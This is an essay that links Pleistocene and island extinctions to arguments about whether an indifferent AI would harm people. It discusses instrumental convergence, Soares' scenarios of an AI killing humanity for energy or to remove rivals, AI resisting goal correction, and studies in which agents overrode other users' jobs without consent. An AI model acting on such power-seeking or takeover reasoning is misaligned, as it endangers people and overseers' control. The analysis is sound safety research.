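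Elsewhere the record was mixed. California's Channel Islands lost two kinds of mammoth around the time people came. Flores, in Indonesia, lost none of its known species when early toolmakers arrived more than a million years ago. It later lost an elephant-like stegodon, a giant stork and a small human species at about the time modern humans appeared, but a volcano also erupted then.

The 5,000-year window is generous, so the lack of a general pattern is not due to too short a window. But the fossil record is thin, and some species have only one dated site. Expecting every loss on an island to follow people's arrival is also a demanding standard, since hunters could have wiped out the elephants and left the rats alone. *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization* instead closely links the arrival of hunter-gatherers to the disappearance of native species in the Mediterranean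 and Caribbean, and reports that Mediterranean islands lost 88.9% of their native mammals around the end of the Pleistocene.

If early islanders really were less destructive, their small numbers are only part of the explanation, because the moa hunters were also few. Whether people stayed and multiplied probably mattered more. A hundred settlers growing by 1% a year become more than 700 in two centuries, but a band that leaves or dies out gives its prey a chance to recover. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Past Humans Not the Cause of Island Extinctions* (2021) mentions several islands that early people abandoned.

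Better weapons do not convincingly explain the difference either. Holdaway and his colleagues describe the moa hunters' equipment as stone tools and fire, which Pleistocene people also had. Later people did have better boats, which took them to remote islands such as New Zealand, where the birds had never met a mammal that hunted on the ground. Pleistocene people mostly reached islands nearer the continents, so some of the difference may be due to the prey.

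Later settlers also brought crops and animals. Patrick Roberts, who worked on the island study, dates serious disruption to the spread of farming and introduced species, and above all to colonial clearance and plantations in the last 500 years. But even later settlement did not have the same effect everywhere. Valenzuela (2021), in *Asynchronous ecological upheavals on the Western Mediterranean islands*, reports that native small mammals survived alongside people for less than 100 years on Mallorca but for more than 7,000 on Sardinia, a much larger island.

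People lived on some of these islands for tens of thousands of years, so a lack of time does not generally explain the difference. Farming, introduced animals and the ability to reach remote islands probably explain most of it. This counts against any version of premise 3 that rests on intelligence alone, because many of the early islanders belonged to our species.

Louys and colleagues conclude that today's extinctions are "not inherent" in people but belong to a more recent culture. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature*, counters that if people caused the continental extinctions, hunter-gatherers were already wiping out species on a vast scale before anyone farmed. Cardini still thinks human destructiveness can change, because culture changes quickly.

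### From islands to continents

The modest form of the argument needs only one clear case, and the moa provide it even if climate alone killed the mammoths, the ground sloths and every other large animal the continents lost. A few hundred or a few thousand people, with stone tools and no wish to end any species, destroyed nine species of moa within a few generations. Hunters who had come for something else wiped out the sea cow, and people have probably wiped out the baiji, which they had no use for. Harm to the vaquita has continued long after it became widely known.

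Island and recent extinctions are not enough to show that people also caused the extinctions on the continents. Paul Martin used New Zealand and Madagascar as models when he developed the overkill hypothesis, but island species are unusually easy to wipe out. They have small populations and little genetic variety, and no neighbouring populations can replace them if they die out. The sea cow, the baiji and the vaquita were similarly vulnerable because the first was confined to a small stretch of coast, the second to one river and the third to the end of one gulf. A mammoth species spread across Siberia, by contrast, could lose herds in one valley and survive in others.

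Perry's team replies that the moa died out even though New Zealand is large and mountainous, with plenty of places to hide. That weakens the objection about size but not the one about inexperience, since mammoths grew up among wolves and lions and so had more reason than moa to fear a hunter on foot. These cases are also weak evidence of how often capable newcomers destroy what they find, because people remember the moa for having died out and rarely discuss islands where the birds survived the settlers' arrival.

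## Why some large animals survived

Elephants, rhinos, tigers and lions have survived alongside people for tens of thousands of years. Writers who compare AI with early humans usually mention the animals that died out, but we can't learn what might have saved those animals by looking only at extinctions.

Many of the largest surviving animals live in Africa and southern Asia. Africa had the lightest losses of any inhabited continent, though it still lost species including an elephant, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog. Something in both regions helped large animals survive.

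### The co-adaptation hypothesis

The usual explanation is that these animals had time to adapt to people. Hominins, the group that includes modern humans and their extinct relatives, have lived in Africa for nearly 7 million years and reached India about 1.5 to 1.7 million years ago. The earliest hominins hunted little or not at all, and their descendants became good hunters only slowly. In each generation, the animals that avoided hominins would have left more young. The naive animals of Australia and the Americas had no chance to adapt gradually.

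Hunting seems to have intensified gradually. *Archaic humans in the Middle Palaeolithic Levant conducted planned and selective intercepts* concludes that archaic people in the eastern Mediterranean ambushed selected aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle, but did not kill them en masse. Researchers widely agree that modern humans did make mass kills after about 50,000 years ago.

Advait Jukar and three colleagues tested the hypothesis with records from 51 fossil sites in India. According to Yale University's *Why do elephants and tigers still roam in India?* (2020), they found that four large species had died out: two relatives of the elephant, a hippo and a zebra-like horse. These made up 20% of India's mammal species heavier than 50 kg. The losses began about 30,000 years ago, some 30,000 years after modern humans arrived. India's extinction rate over the last 50,000 years was close to that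 of eastern and southern Africa, but about two-fifths of South America's and a quarter of North America's or Australia's.

The Indian dates are weak, however. Turvey, Sathe and colleagues (2021), in *Late Quaternary megafaunal extinctions in India*, accept up to four extinctions but think their timing and causes remain poorly understood. Most of the dates come from surrounding sediment or shells, not from the extinct animals, and the team tried to date remains from six sites without success. The University of Wollongong's *Ancient Indian mammals’ remarkable story of survival* reports that 20 of 21 mammal groups present in India up to 200,000 years ago still live there. But that figure is based on bones from caves, and Turvey and colleagues note that India's dated caves generally lack the large species that died out.

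Jukar's team also found that earlier hominins had little or no effect on India's animals, perhaps because they preferred smaller prey such as monkeys and rodents. This fits awkwardly with the hypothesis, because if those hominins seldom hunted large animals, the animals would have faced little pressure to evolve defences against them.

What defences the animals would have had is also unclear. Svenning and colleagues point out that heavily hunted animals today tend to become smaller and breed more, but fear is the more obvious candidate. In Greater Kruger National Park in South Africa, researchers played recordings to 19 species, and 95% of the species ran more often or faster from human voices than from lion sounds. *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* (McGann, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in Tasmania, in which kangaroos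 and three other marsupials fled in 44% of trials when they heard people talking calmly, but in only 19% when they heard dogs barking.

African animals are not alone in fearing people more than other predators. The Tasmanian result is weak evidence of how kangaroos reacted to the first Australians, because people have hunted these species for millennia and any that never learned to run may have died out. But it does suggest that animals can become wary of people without living alongside them for millions of years.

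### Whether the vulnerable species had already gone

Paul Martin raised another possibility, that early hominins wiped out Africa's most vulnerable animals long ago, so modern humans met only the tougher ones. Giant tortoises fit this pattern well. According to Svenning and colleagues, the largest disappeared first from Africa, then from mainland Eurasia, and much later from Australia, the Americas and many islands. Early hominins also ate some very large mammals. *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)* (Dominguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues, 2026) describes one case, though people can eat elephants for a very long time without driving them extinct.

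Timing is the best way to test this idea. If hominins caused the earlier losses, the losses should have sped up when hominins began making stone tools, or when the more capable *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago. Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2018), in *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores*, looked for such a speed-up among eastern African plant-eaters weighing more than about a tonne. They found a steady decline that began 4.6 million years ago, more than a million years before the first evidence that hominins ate meat. The only hominin known from that time was *Ardipithecus*, an ape-like animal without stone tools. The team instead attributes the decline to falling carbon dioxide levels and the spread of grass, which replaced the trees and shrubs that many of the largest animals fed on (ASU News, *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant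 African mammals*, 2018).

The causes of later losses are harder to identify. *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* (Lauer, Lawing and colleagues, 2023) found that whole branches of the herbivore family tree began disappearing from eastern Africa around the time *Homo erectus* appeared. The climate became drier and less stable at about the same time, so the timing fits either cause. But the number of herbivore species kept rising until about a million years ago, which would be surprising if *Homo erectus* had been driving many of them extinct.

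The newest study, *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* (Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger case for climate. It modelled 396 African species of hoofed mammals and elephants over 23 million years. As Africa dried out, extinction rates tripled among animals of all sizes, but smaller species replaced more of their losses because they split into new species faster. In the driest periods, species under 45 kg died out only slightly faster than those over a tonne but produced new species 2.2 times as fast. Hunters therefore need not have targeted the largest animals for their diversity to decline.

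That model includes no measure of hominin numbers or abilities, so it can't rule out that hominins contributed. Cantalapiedra and colleagues accept that people may have caused some extinctions, but they find no sign that African losses over the last 130,000 years fell more heavily on large species. Svenning and colleagues find that African losses did fall more heavily on large species, but they compare all land mammals, including rodents and bats, whereas the 2026 study compares hoofed mammals and elephants with one another.

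In Cosmos' *Ancient African extinctions*, the ecologist Chris Johnson said that he found the 2018 result fairly convincing, but that carnivores are probably a better place to look for the effects of early hominins. Hominins could have harmed carnivores without hunting them, by driving them off their kills.

Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, studied fossils of 88 carnivore species, of which only nine still live in the region. Over four million years, the extinction rate of small carnivores stayed flat, while that of carnivores heavier than about 21 kg rose as hominin brains grew and forest shrank. Brain growth and forest loss tracked each other so closely that the team couldn't separate their effects using the fossils, so it turned to present-day Africa. Large carnivores now make up a smaller share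 of all carnivores where people have changed the land more, but forest cover makes little difference. The researchers estimated that if climate and forest had affected carnivores in the past as they do today, the share of large carnivores would have stayed nearly constant, but it fell.

This clever test assumes that sabre-toothed cats would have responded to forest loss as lions and leopards do now. People today also have guns and farms, so we can learn little from them about hominins with thorn branches and hand-axes. Early hominins could plausibly have removed the vulnerable species of carnivores and tortoises, but climate better explains the early losses of giant plant-eaters.

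### Fast breeding and places to hide

Some animals survived even in the regions with the heaviest losses. Johnson (2002), in *Determinants of loss of mammal species during the Late Quaternary ‘megafauna’ extinctions*, compared extinct and surviving mammals in Australia, the Americas, northern Eurasia and Madagascar. Most lemur species heavier than 8 kg died out, but the threshold for deer was about 370 kg. Lemurs and deer near these thresholds bred at similar rates. Across nine groups of mammals, species whose females each produced about one young a year had a roughly even chance of dying out, and slower breeders were more likely to die out. Small size helped mainly because small animals usually breed faster.

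Johnson had to estimate the breeding rates of extinct species from their living relatives, and could not include groups that vanished completely, such as the mammoths, in the comparison. Breeding rate also explains less about when species disappeared. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul’s megafauna* reaches that conclusion for Sahul, the landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea when sea levels were lower.

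Slow breeding is also not always a weakness. Over the 23 million years that Cantalapiedra and colleagues studied, large African herbivores died out less often than small ones, probably because they ranged widely and could cope with local shortages. Slow breeding becomes dangerous when something new, such as hunters with spears, starts killing animals that used to live long lives.

Johnson found 29 slow-breeding species that survived anyway. Three-quarters lived in forests, mountains or other places where hunters could not see far, compared with 42% of the extinct species. Most lived in trees, and many were active at night. Only three had no such protection: the short-beaked echidna, the American bison and the European bison. Hunters have since come close to wiping out both bison species.

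This comparison also weakens the case for co-adaptation. Animals in northern Eurasia had lived with Neanderthals and other hominins, yet slow-breeding species there fared at least as badly as those in Australia and the Americas. The region lost fewer large species because more of its species bred fast. Johnson did not analyse Africa or southern Asia, where hominins had been present for longer, so adaptation may still have helped the animals there.

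A wide geographic range also helped. Jukar's team notes that Asian elephants and tigers once lived from Turkey to Southeast Asia, while the extinct Indian species lived only on the subcontinent.

Remote refuges protected animals only until people, or the animals they brought, arrived. The thylacine disappeared from mainland Australia at about the time people introduced the dingo, but survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. It lasted there until European settlers brought sheep and offered bounties for killing thylacines.

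### Wild aurochs and domestic cattle

People kept the aurochs alive because it was useful, but only in domesticated form. The last wild one died in Poland in 1627, while there are now more than a billion cattle. The Indian aurochs also survives only in its domestic descendants, humped zebu cattle. At least one of the two domestic camel species has outlived its wild form too.

Mammoths and cattle were both useful as food, but cattle did better because herders could own them, guard them and control their breeding. A herder who spared a cow could expect a calf the next year, but a rival band might kill any mammoth that hunters spared. Herding also depends on the animal, since few large species will live and breed in captivity. It did not protect the aurochs that stayed wild, because people kept hunting them and took more of the animals' land for crops and livestock.

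The aurochs is among the most successful large animals ever, judged by its number of living descendants, but it is much less clear that those descendants, domestic cattle, are well off. Farmers decide where cattle live, whether they breed and when they die. Most beef cattle die within a few years of birth, although they could live for fifteen or more. A wild elephant in a shrinking forest has far more freedom than a cow, but its species has a worse future. Whether cattle or dogs show that a weaker party can prosper beside a stronger one therefore depends on whether "prosper" refers to numbers, welfare or freedom.

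### Deliberate protection

In the last century, people have also saved large animals on purpose. Hunters had wiped out the European bison in the wild by the late 1920s, and conservationists bred it back from a few captive animals. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe now has more than 160 times as many bison as in the early 1960s. Beavers have increased by a similar factor, wolves have increased more than 19-fold, and red deer and wild boar have each more than quadrupled. The increases for bison and beavers are so large partly because so few were left then.

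Most such recoveries have happened in richer countries. Worldwide, about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kg or more are vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered, and another 12% are close to becoming so. These species include elephants and rhinos, whose ancestors survived earlier hunters. In China, elephants, rhinos and tigers have lost much of their range over the last few thousand years, and a species of gibbon, a species of water buffalo and a wild relative of the horse have died out. Long experience of people may once have protected Asia's large animals, but it is no longer enough.

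Fast breeding, life in the treetops and a remote range protected animals regardless of what people wanted, but these defences grow weaker as people clear forests and reach more places. Laws and public tolerance can protect even an animal with no defence of its own, such as the European bison. Cardini argues that the same abilities that made people so destructive could help them restore what they have damaged, and the bison is a good example. But people have to keep choosing to protect an animal. Svenning and colleagues credit the European recoveries to growing public tolerance, but as wolves have returned and deer have spread, some people have already called for their numbers to be reduced.

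## Why an indifferent agent might take what others need

European bison survive because enough people want them to. An indifferent agent has no such wish, but indifference alone does no damage. To explain why such an agent might cause harm, writers on AI need a reason for it to want what others live on. They have looked for that reason in the logic of pursuing goals, so their argument doesn't depend on what killed the mammoths.

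### Goals that serve other goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that the instrumental goals Hawking mentioned, survival and resources, could make even an AI with a harmless purpose dangerous. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to have these goals unless their makers took specific steps to prevent it. A machine whose purpose is to make paperclips will make no more of them if someone switches it off, and fewer if someone reprograms it to make staples. It therefore has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no fear of death.

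Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. He called an instrumental goal *convergent* if it would help agents with many final goals in many situations. He also proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If this is right, greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI kind.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asked how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. He imagined an agent with randomly chosen goals that must choose between two positions. If the first position offers everything the second does and more, the agent will probably choose the first, since it can't do worse there and may do better. If the first expands its options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

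Most real choices open some options and close others. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, and the other nine share the remaining probability equally. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine will take the first position. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else will take the second, because the first gives it at most about an 11% chance of getting that outcome. Neither position gives more power to agents in general, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

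Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default. The claim is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It may be of little use in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking more power is risky and uses up resources.

### Taking resources from a region that does not matter to the agent

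Tarsney's agents seek power, but power for one agent doesn't always mean loss for another. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models what happens to a place that an AI does not care about. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total score is the sum of its scores for each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. It can still take resources from that region and use them elsewhere.

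Suppose the agent can extract resources from the region and eventually recover at least as much as it used to extract them, as a solar panel eventually generates the energy that went into making it. If those resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes taking them. This is because the region's state doesn't matter to the agent, so a plan that leaves the region alone gives up something useful and gains nothing in return.

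Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells marked 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a cell, which destroys the cell and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of four cells each. The agent's own region starts as 0000. People live in the other region and like to keep it as 1010. If the agent uses only its own region, it has to burn two cells to change the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four of the people's cells instead, it ends with four 1s.

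An agent with some interest in the people's region won't necessarily leave it alone. If it wants 1s there too, it will either change the 0s to 1s or burn them, and the people lose their 1010 either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that an agent with a limited interest in the region's state will still take resources from it if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

In this model, an agent takes resources from the Earth if doing so yields more than it uses up. The agent can also take resources from space, so the Earth isn't protected by the common reply that a powerful AI would go to space because there is far more energy there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give rough figures for land: each square metre receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter. Burning all the living matter would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days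 of sunlight. They think it implausible that taking these resources would use up more than it yields.

However, while the agent's machines are doing one job, they can't do another. If they would gather energy faster on Mercury, sending them to cut down forests is a waste until the agent has machines to spare. The theorem covers only extraction that uses resources the rest of the plan leaves free, so it applies to an agent with spare capacity. It doesn't show how soon an AI would have that capacity.

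The model's agent is also unrealistic in ways that Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. It always finds the best possible plan, exists outside the world it acts on, and treats other agents as a predictable part of its environment. Thorstad examines this model and several others in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* and, according to Tarsney, concludes that none of them strongly supports worries about catastrophe. But the models do at least refute the idea that an indifferent agent would have no reason to interfere with anyone.

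### A goal that leaves something out

An AI may also be indifferent to something because the people who wrote its goal forgot to include it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, everything its goal omits will be at the lowest level possible. If anything were above that level, the robot could still convert a little of it into something its goal includes.

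Suppose a farm and a town downstream share a river that supplies 100 units of water a day. People value both the harvest and the town's water, and each extra unit of either matters less than the one before. We can model people's welfare as the square root of the farm's water plus the square root of the town's. Somebody puts an AI in charge of the river and tells it only to maximise the harvest, so its score is just the square root of the farm's water.

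| Water for the farm | Water for the town | AI's score | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the farm starts with 20 units, the AI's diversions raise welfare until each side has half the water, and someone who judged the AI at that point would call it a success. The AI then keeps diverting water until the town has none. The last five units raise its score by less than 3%, but an agent that gives the town no weight will take them however small the gain.

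Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that losing everything the goal omits is not always a disaster. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which people's welfare must fall below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall low enough to do very great harm. A town that lost only its fountains, for example, would not meet the second condition.

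Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied how much a goal would have to include to be safe. They consider a very capable AI with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. To be safe, such a goal must identify a great many safe outcomes, because any particular one will probably be unattainable.

In the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' model, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any given outcome. Their formula then implies that people must supply at least 4 million bits of information, about half a megabyte, for the AI to reach a safe outcome even half the time. That is very little data by today's standards, but they expect the real requirement to be astronomically larger, since describing a single outcome for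 a coding agent might take terabytes and the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, their main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to clusters of similar outcomes and leave more realistic kinds of learning for later work.

Under the same conditions, an AI that acts simply or at random is safe, because reaching an extreme outcome takes skill. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an AI with suitably limited capabilities can make people better off even if its goal is incomplete, much as the first 30 units of diverted water did.

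One possible remedy is to give the AI a goal it can finish. If someone asks it for a score of 7 instead of the highest score possible, it needs only 49 units of water and has no further use for the town's. It may want a reserve in case of drought, but that reserve has a limit too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are less confident that such goals are safe, because an AI that needs only a good-enough result could get it by building a second AI that maximises.

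People could also keep correcting the goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular corrections guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in. The robot must also let people change its goal, and if Omohundro is right, a capable AI will have a reason to prevent that.

### Why Soares thinks an indifferent AI would kill people

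Nate Soares, who co-wrote the regions model, makes the argument in everyday language in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He expects an AI that is far more capable than people and wholly indifferent to them to kill everyone, for several independent reasons. These reasons match the routes to harm without malice described earlier.

One reason is that an AI could burn living things for energy, which would let it think faster or launch space probes sooner. Soares adds that the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wants as many galaxies as possible would value even a short head start. This reason applies only to an AI whose goals have no limit in space or time. An AI that wants to run one port well, or to prove one theorem, has no use for galaxies. The theorem-proving AI might still want more computers to be surer of its proof, but each one would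 improve its chance of being right by less than the last.

The AI could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the sun with machinery to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, finds it more plausible that industry growing as fast as it can would ruin the climate people depend on as a by-product. Both possibilities assume that the AI has already escaped human control. An AI that has to buy land, obtain permits and pay for electricity can't build on that scale unless people let it. People sometimes let known damage continue, as the vaquita porpoise's decline shows, but they usually care more about their own survival than about another species'.

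The last reason is to remove people because they could pose a threat. People who have built one superintelligent AI could build another that might seriously rival the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to watch them all indefinitely. But an AI weak enough to fear people would take a great risk by attacking them, and one strong enough to attack safely might be able to prevent a rival by taking over the few factories that make advanced chips. The motive is strongest for an AI between these extremes, or for one already in a fight. Christiano likewise considers this motive more plausible for weak AI systems than for very powerful ones.

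Agents with different goals often find ways to live together. Countries and companies that want incompatible things mostly trade, keep their distance or accept common rules, because they would lose more by fighting. Tarsney points out that an agent can have power without anyone else losing out. In his example, several friends order a pizza, and each would happily go along with whatever the others suggested. Each then has complete power over the toppings and takes nothing from anyone.

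Soares answers that people kept great numbers of horses while they needed them, but the population fell sharply once people had cars. Most of the remaining horses exist because some people like them. He argues that an AI that could turn the matter in people's bodies into better trading partners would likewise stop trading with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that cooperation may be the best way for an AI to get what it wants from people, as long as it isn't much more powerful than all of humanity. So both sides largely agree about an AI roughly as powerful as humanity, but disagree about whether any AI will become powerful enough to do without people.

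Soares says his conclusion covers only an utterly indifferent AI, and that expecting AI to be indifferent takes a separate argument. Christiano replies that sparing people would require so little of a powerful AI that even slight concern for them could be enough, which is the subject of the next section. He thinks war between AI systems is a more likely cause of human extinction. A few days' delay hardly matters to an AI with no rivals, but it could decide a war, so warring AI systems might take people's resources even if all of them would rather not.

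### Harm that no single agent intends

Many agents can also do great damage together even if each does only a little. Hunters who shared an open-access herd could wipe it out without any of them wanting to. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, these institutions will have less reason to look after people. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies, for example, depends less on its citizens' income and goodwill. Each replacement may be sensible, since the AI is cheaper or better and a company that refuses to use it may lose to competitors that do.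 People could gradually lose their influence over society, and eventually perhaps the means to feed themselves, without any AI seizing power or even having a goal that conflicts with theirs.

This version of the argument is harder to dismiss than Soares's because it doesn't require a superintelligent AI or an unlimited goal. But it does require people to keep giving up influence and never take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can delegate decisions without losing control of them, since they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to regain control. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the losses would reinforce one another, because people who have lost economic influence will find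 it harder to defend their political rights.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could also change what AI systems are like. Natural selection requires only that things vary, that they pass on their traits, and that those traits affect how widely they spread. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies use more copies of those that perform well. If systems that ignore rules or resist replacement bring in more money, they may spread even though nobody set out to build them. This could answer the biologist who told Hawking that machines, unlike animals, have no evolutionary history of competing for resources.

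Selection doesn't always favour selfishness, however. People have bred dogs for obedience and friendliness for thousands of years, and buyers may likewise prefer AI systems that do as they are told. Much depends on whether buyers can recognise the behaviour they want. A dog breeder can see which puppies bite, but a company may not notice that its AI takes improper shortcuts, especially if they harm someone else.

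### How AI agents handle a shared resource

GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of how groups of AI agents share resources. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month from a full lake, they can fish indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month. Most of the language models the team tested fished the lake out, and even the best sustained their resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

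Those models are now very old. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested much newer ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios where several people wanted something from the same resource and there was not enough for everybody. In some runs, a single AI agent acted for all of them. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message each other. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as a percentage of the best possible result.

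| Shared resource | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Machines that test code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth set of scenarios, groups of people ordered food or booked trips together, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

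The computing budget is the closest of these to the hunters' herd, but the agents did not race each other to use it up. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% to 10%. Much of the budget that teams did spend went to jobs that never finished. If no agent takes charge of a shared resource, the group may waste it instead of exhausting it.

Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did it. Groups usually scored higher in the runs where this happened, so an agent that overrides others may raise the group's score while harming particular people. That would look like a success if only the group's score were measured. An AI model judged whether the owners had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check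 its judgements against human ones.

Better communication did not reliably improve results. At the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents that could not send messages did better than those that could (81.0% against 69.5%), perhaps because all the agents could read the same patient notes. When the facts arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team with messaging failed to book a patient in time, the agent in charge had every relevant fact in 57% of cases. It usually offered a later day instead of moving somebody's routine appointment. Clear instructions, including those to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, raised the team's result to 95.3%, above the single agent's.

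This suggests that many of the failures came from poor priorities and procedures, which people can correct. The agents had no stake of their own in the outcome, and a reasonable compromise existed in each situation. The results therefore show how easily separate agents can serve a group badly, but they are little evidence of what agents with deeply opposed goals would do.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

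Agents can also neglect outsiders while working toward the same goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

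The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to decide how many lives to risk for the sake of the budget.

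Teams often risked more lives than a single agent using the same model. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points lower for teams of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Two less capable models had gaps of only 1 and 5 points. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

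On average across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd may fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix it when they did. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

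The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the same behaviours accounted for part of the gap in only one model. Another AI model, which had each run's outcome beforehand, identified the behaviours by reading the agents' transcripts. It had to support its judgements with quotations, but the outcomes could still have influenced them. This study and *Worse Together* both came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and this study tested only Anthropic's models.

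The same models protected more patients when they worked alone, so the agents in these teams were not simply indifferent. Each stayed within its assigned task, which is usually what people want from an AI. The patients suffered because nobody had the task of protecting them. An AI can contribute to this kind of harm even when its goals aren't bad and include the victims' interests.

It was also fairly easy to prevent. The most effective measure was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one programmer responsibility for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

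A company can appoint such a safety lead for its own agents. Appointing one is much harder when the agents belong to different people and meet only because they use the same resource. As Paliskara and colleagues note, nobody can assume that such groups will have a leader. Rival companies or governments would have to agree on one and accept decisions that went against them.

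## How much concern it takes to spare the weaker party

Christiano's comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* is probably the strongest reply to the argument from indifference. If sparing people requires a powerful AI to give up almost nothing, slight concern for them could save them even after the AI has escaped human control and even if it wants all the resources it can get.

### What sparing people would cost

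Christiano guesses that a very powerful AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. The main drawback of sparing people is delay, because the AI would have to expand its industry carefully enough to keep the Earth livable. He thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. If an AI could keep gathering resources for about ten billion years, a month would be about one part in 120 billion of that time, which is within his range.

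An AI could also leave the Earth its sunlight and lose very little. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for the Earth, it would give up a little under half a billionth of the sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but that isn't a reason for him to hand it over.

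But Yudkowsky also says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, so the small amount of resources needed to spare people matters a great deal if the AI has any wish to keep them alive.

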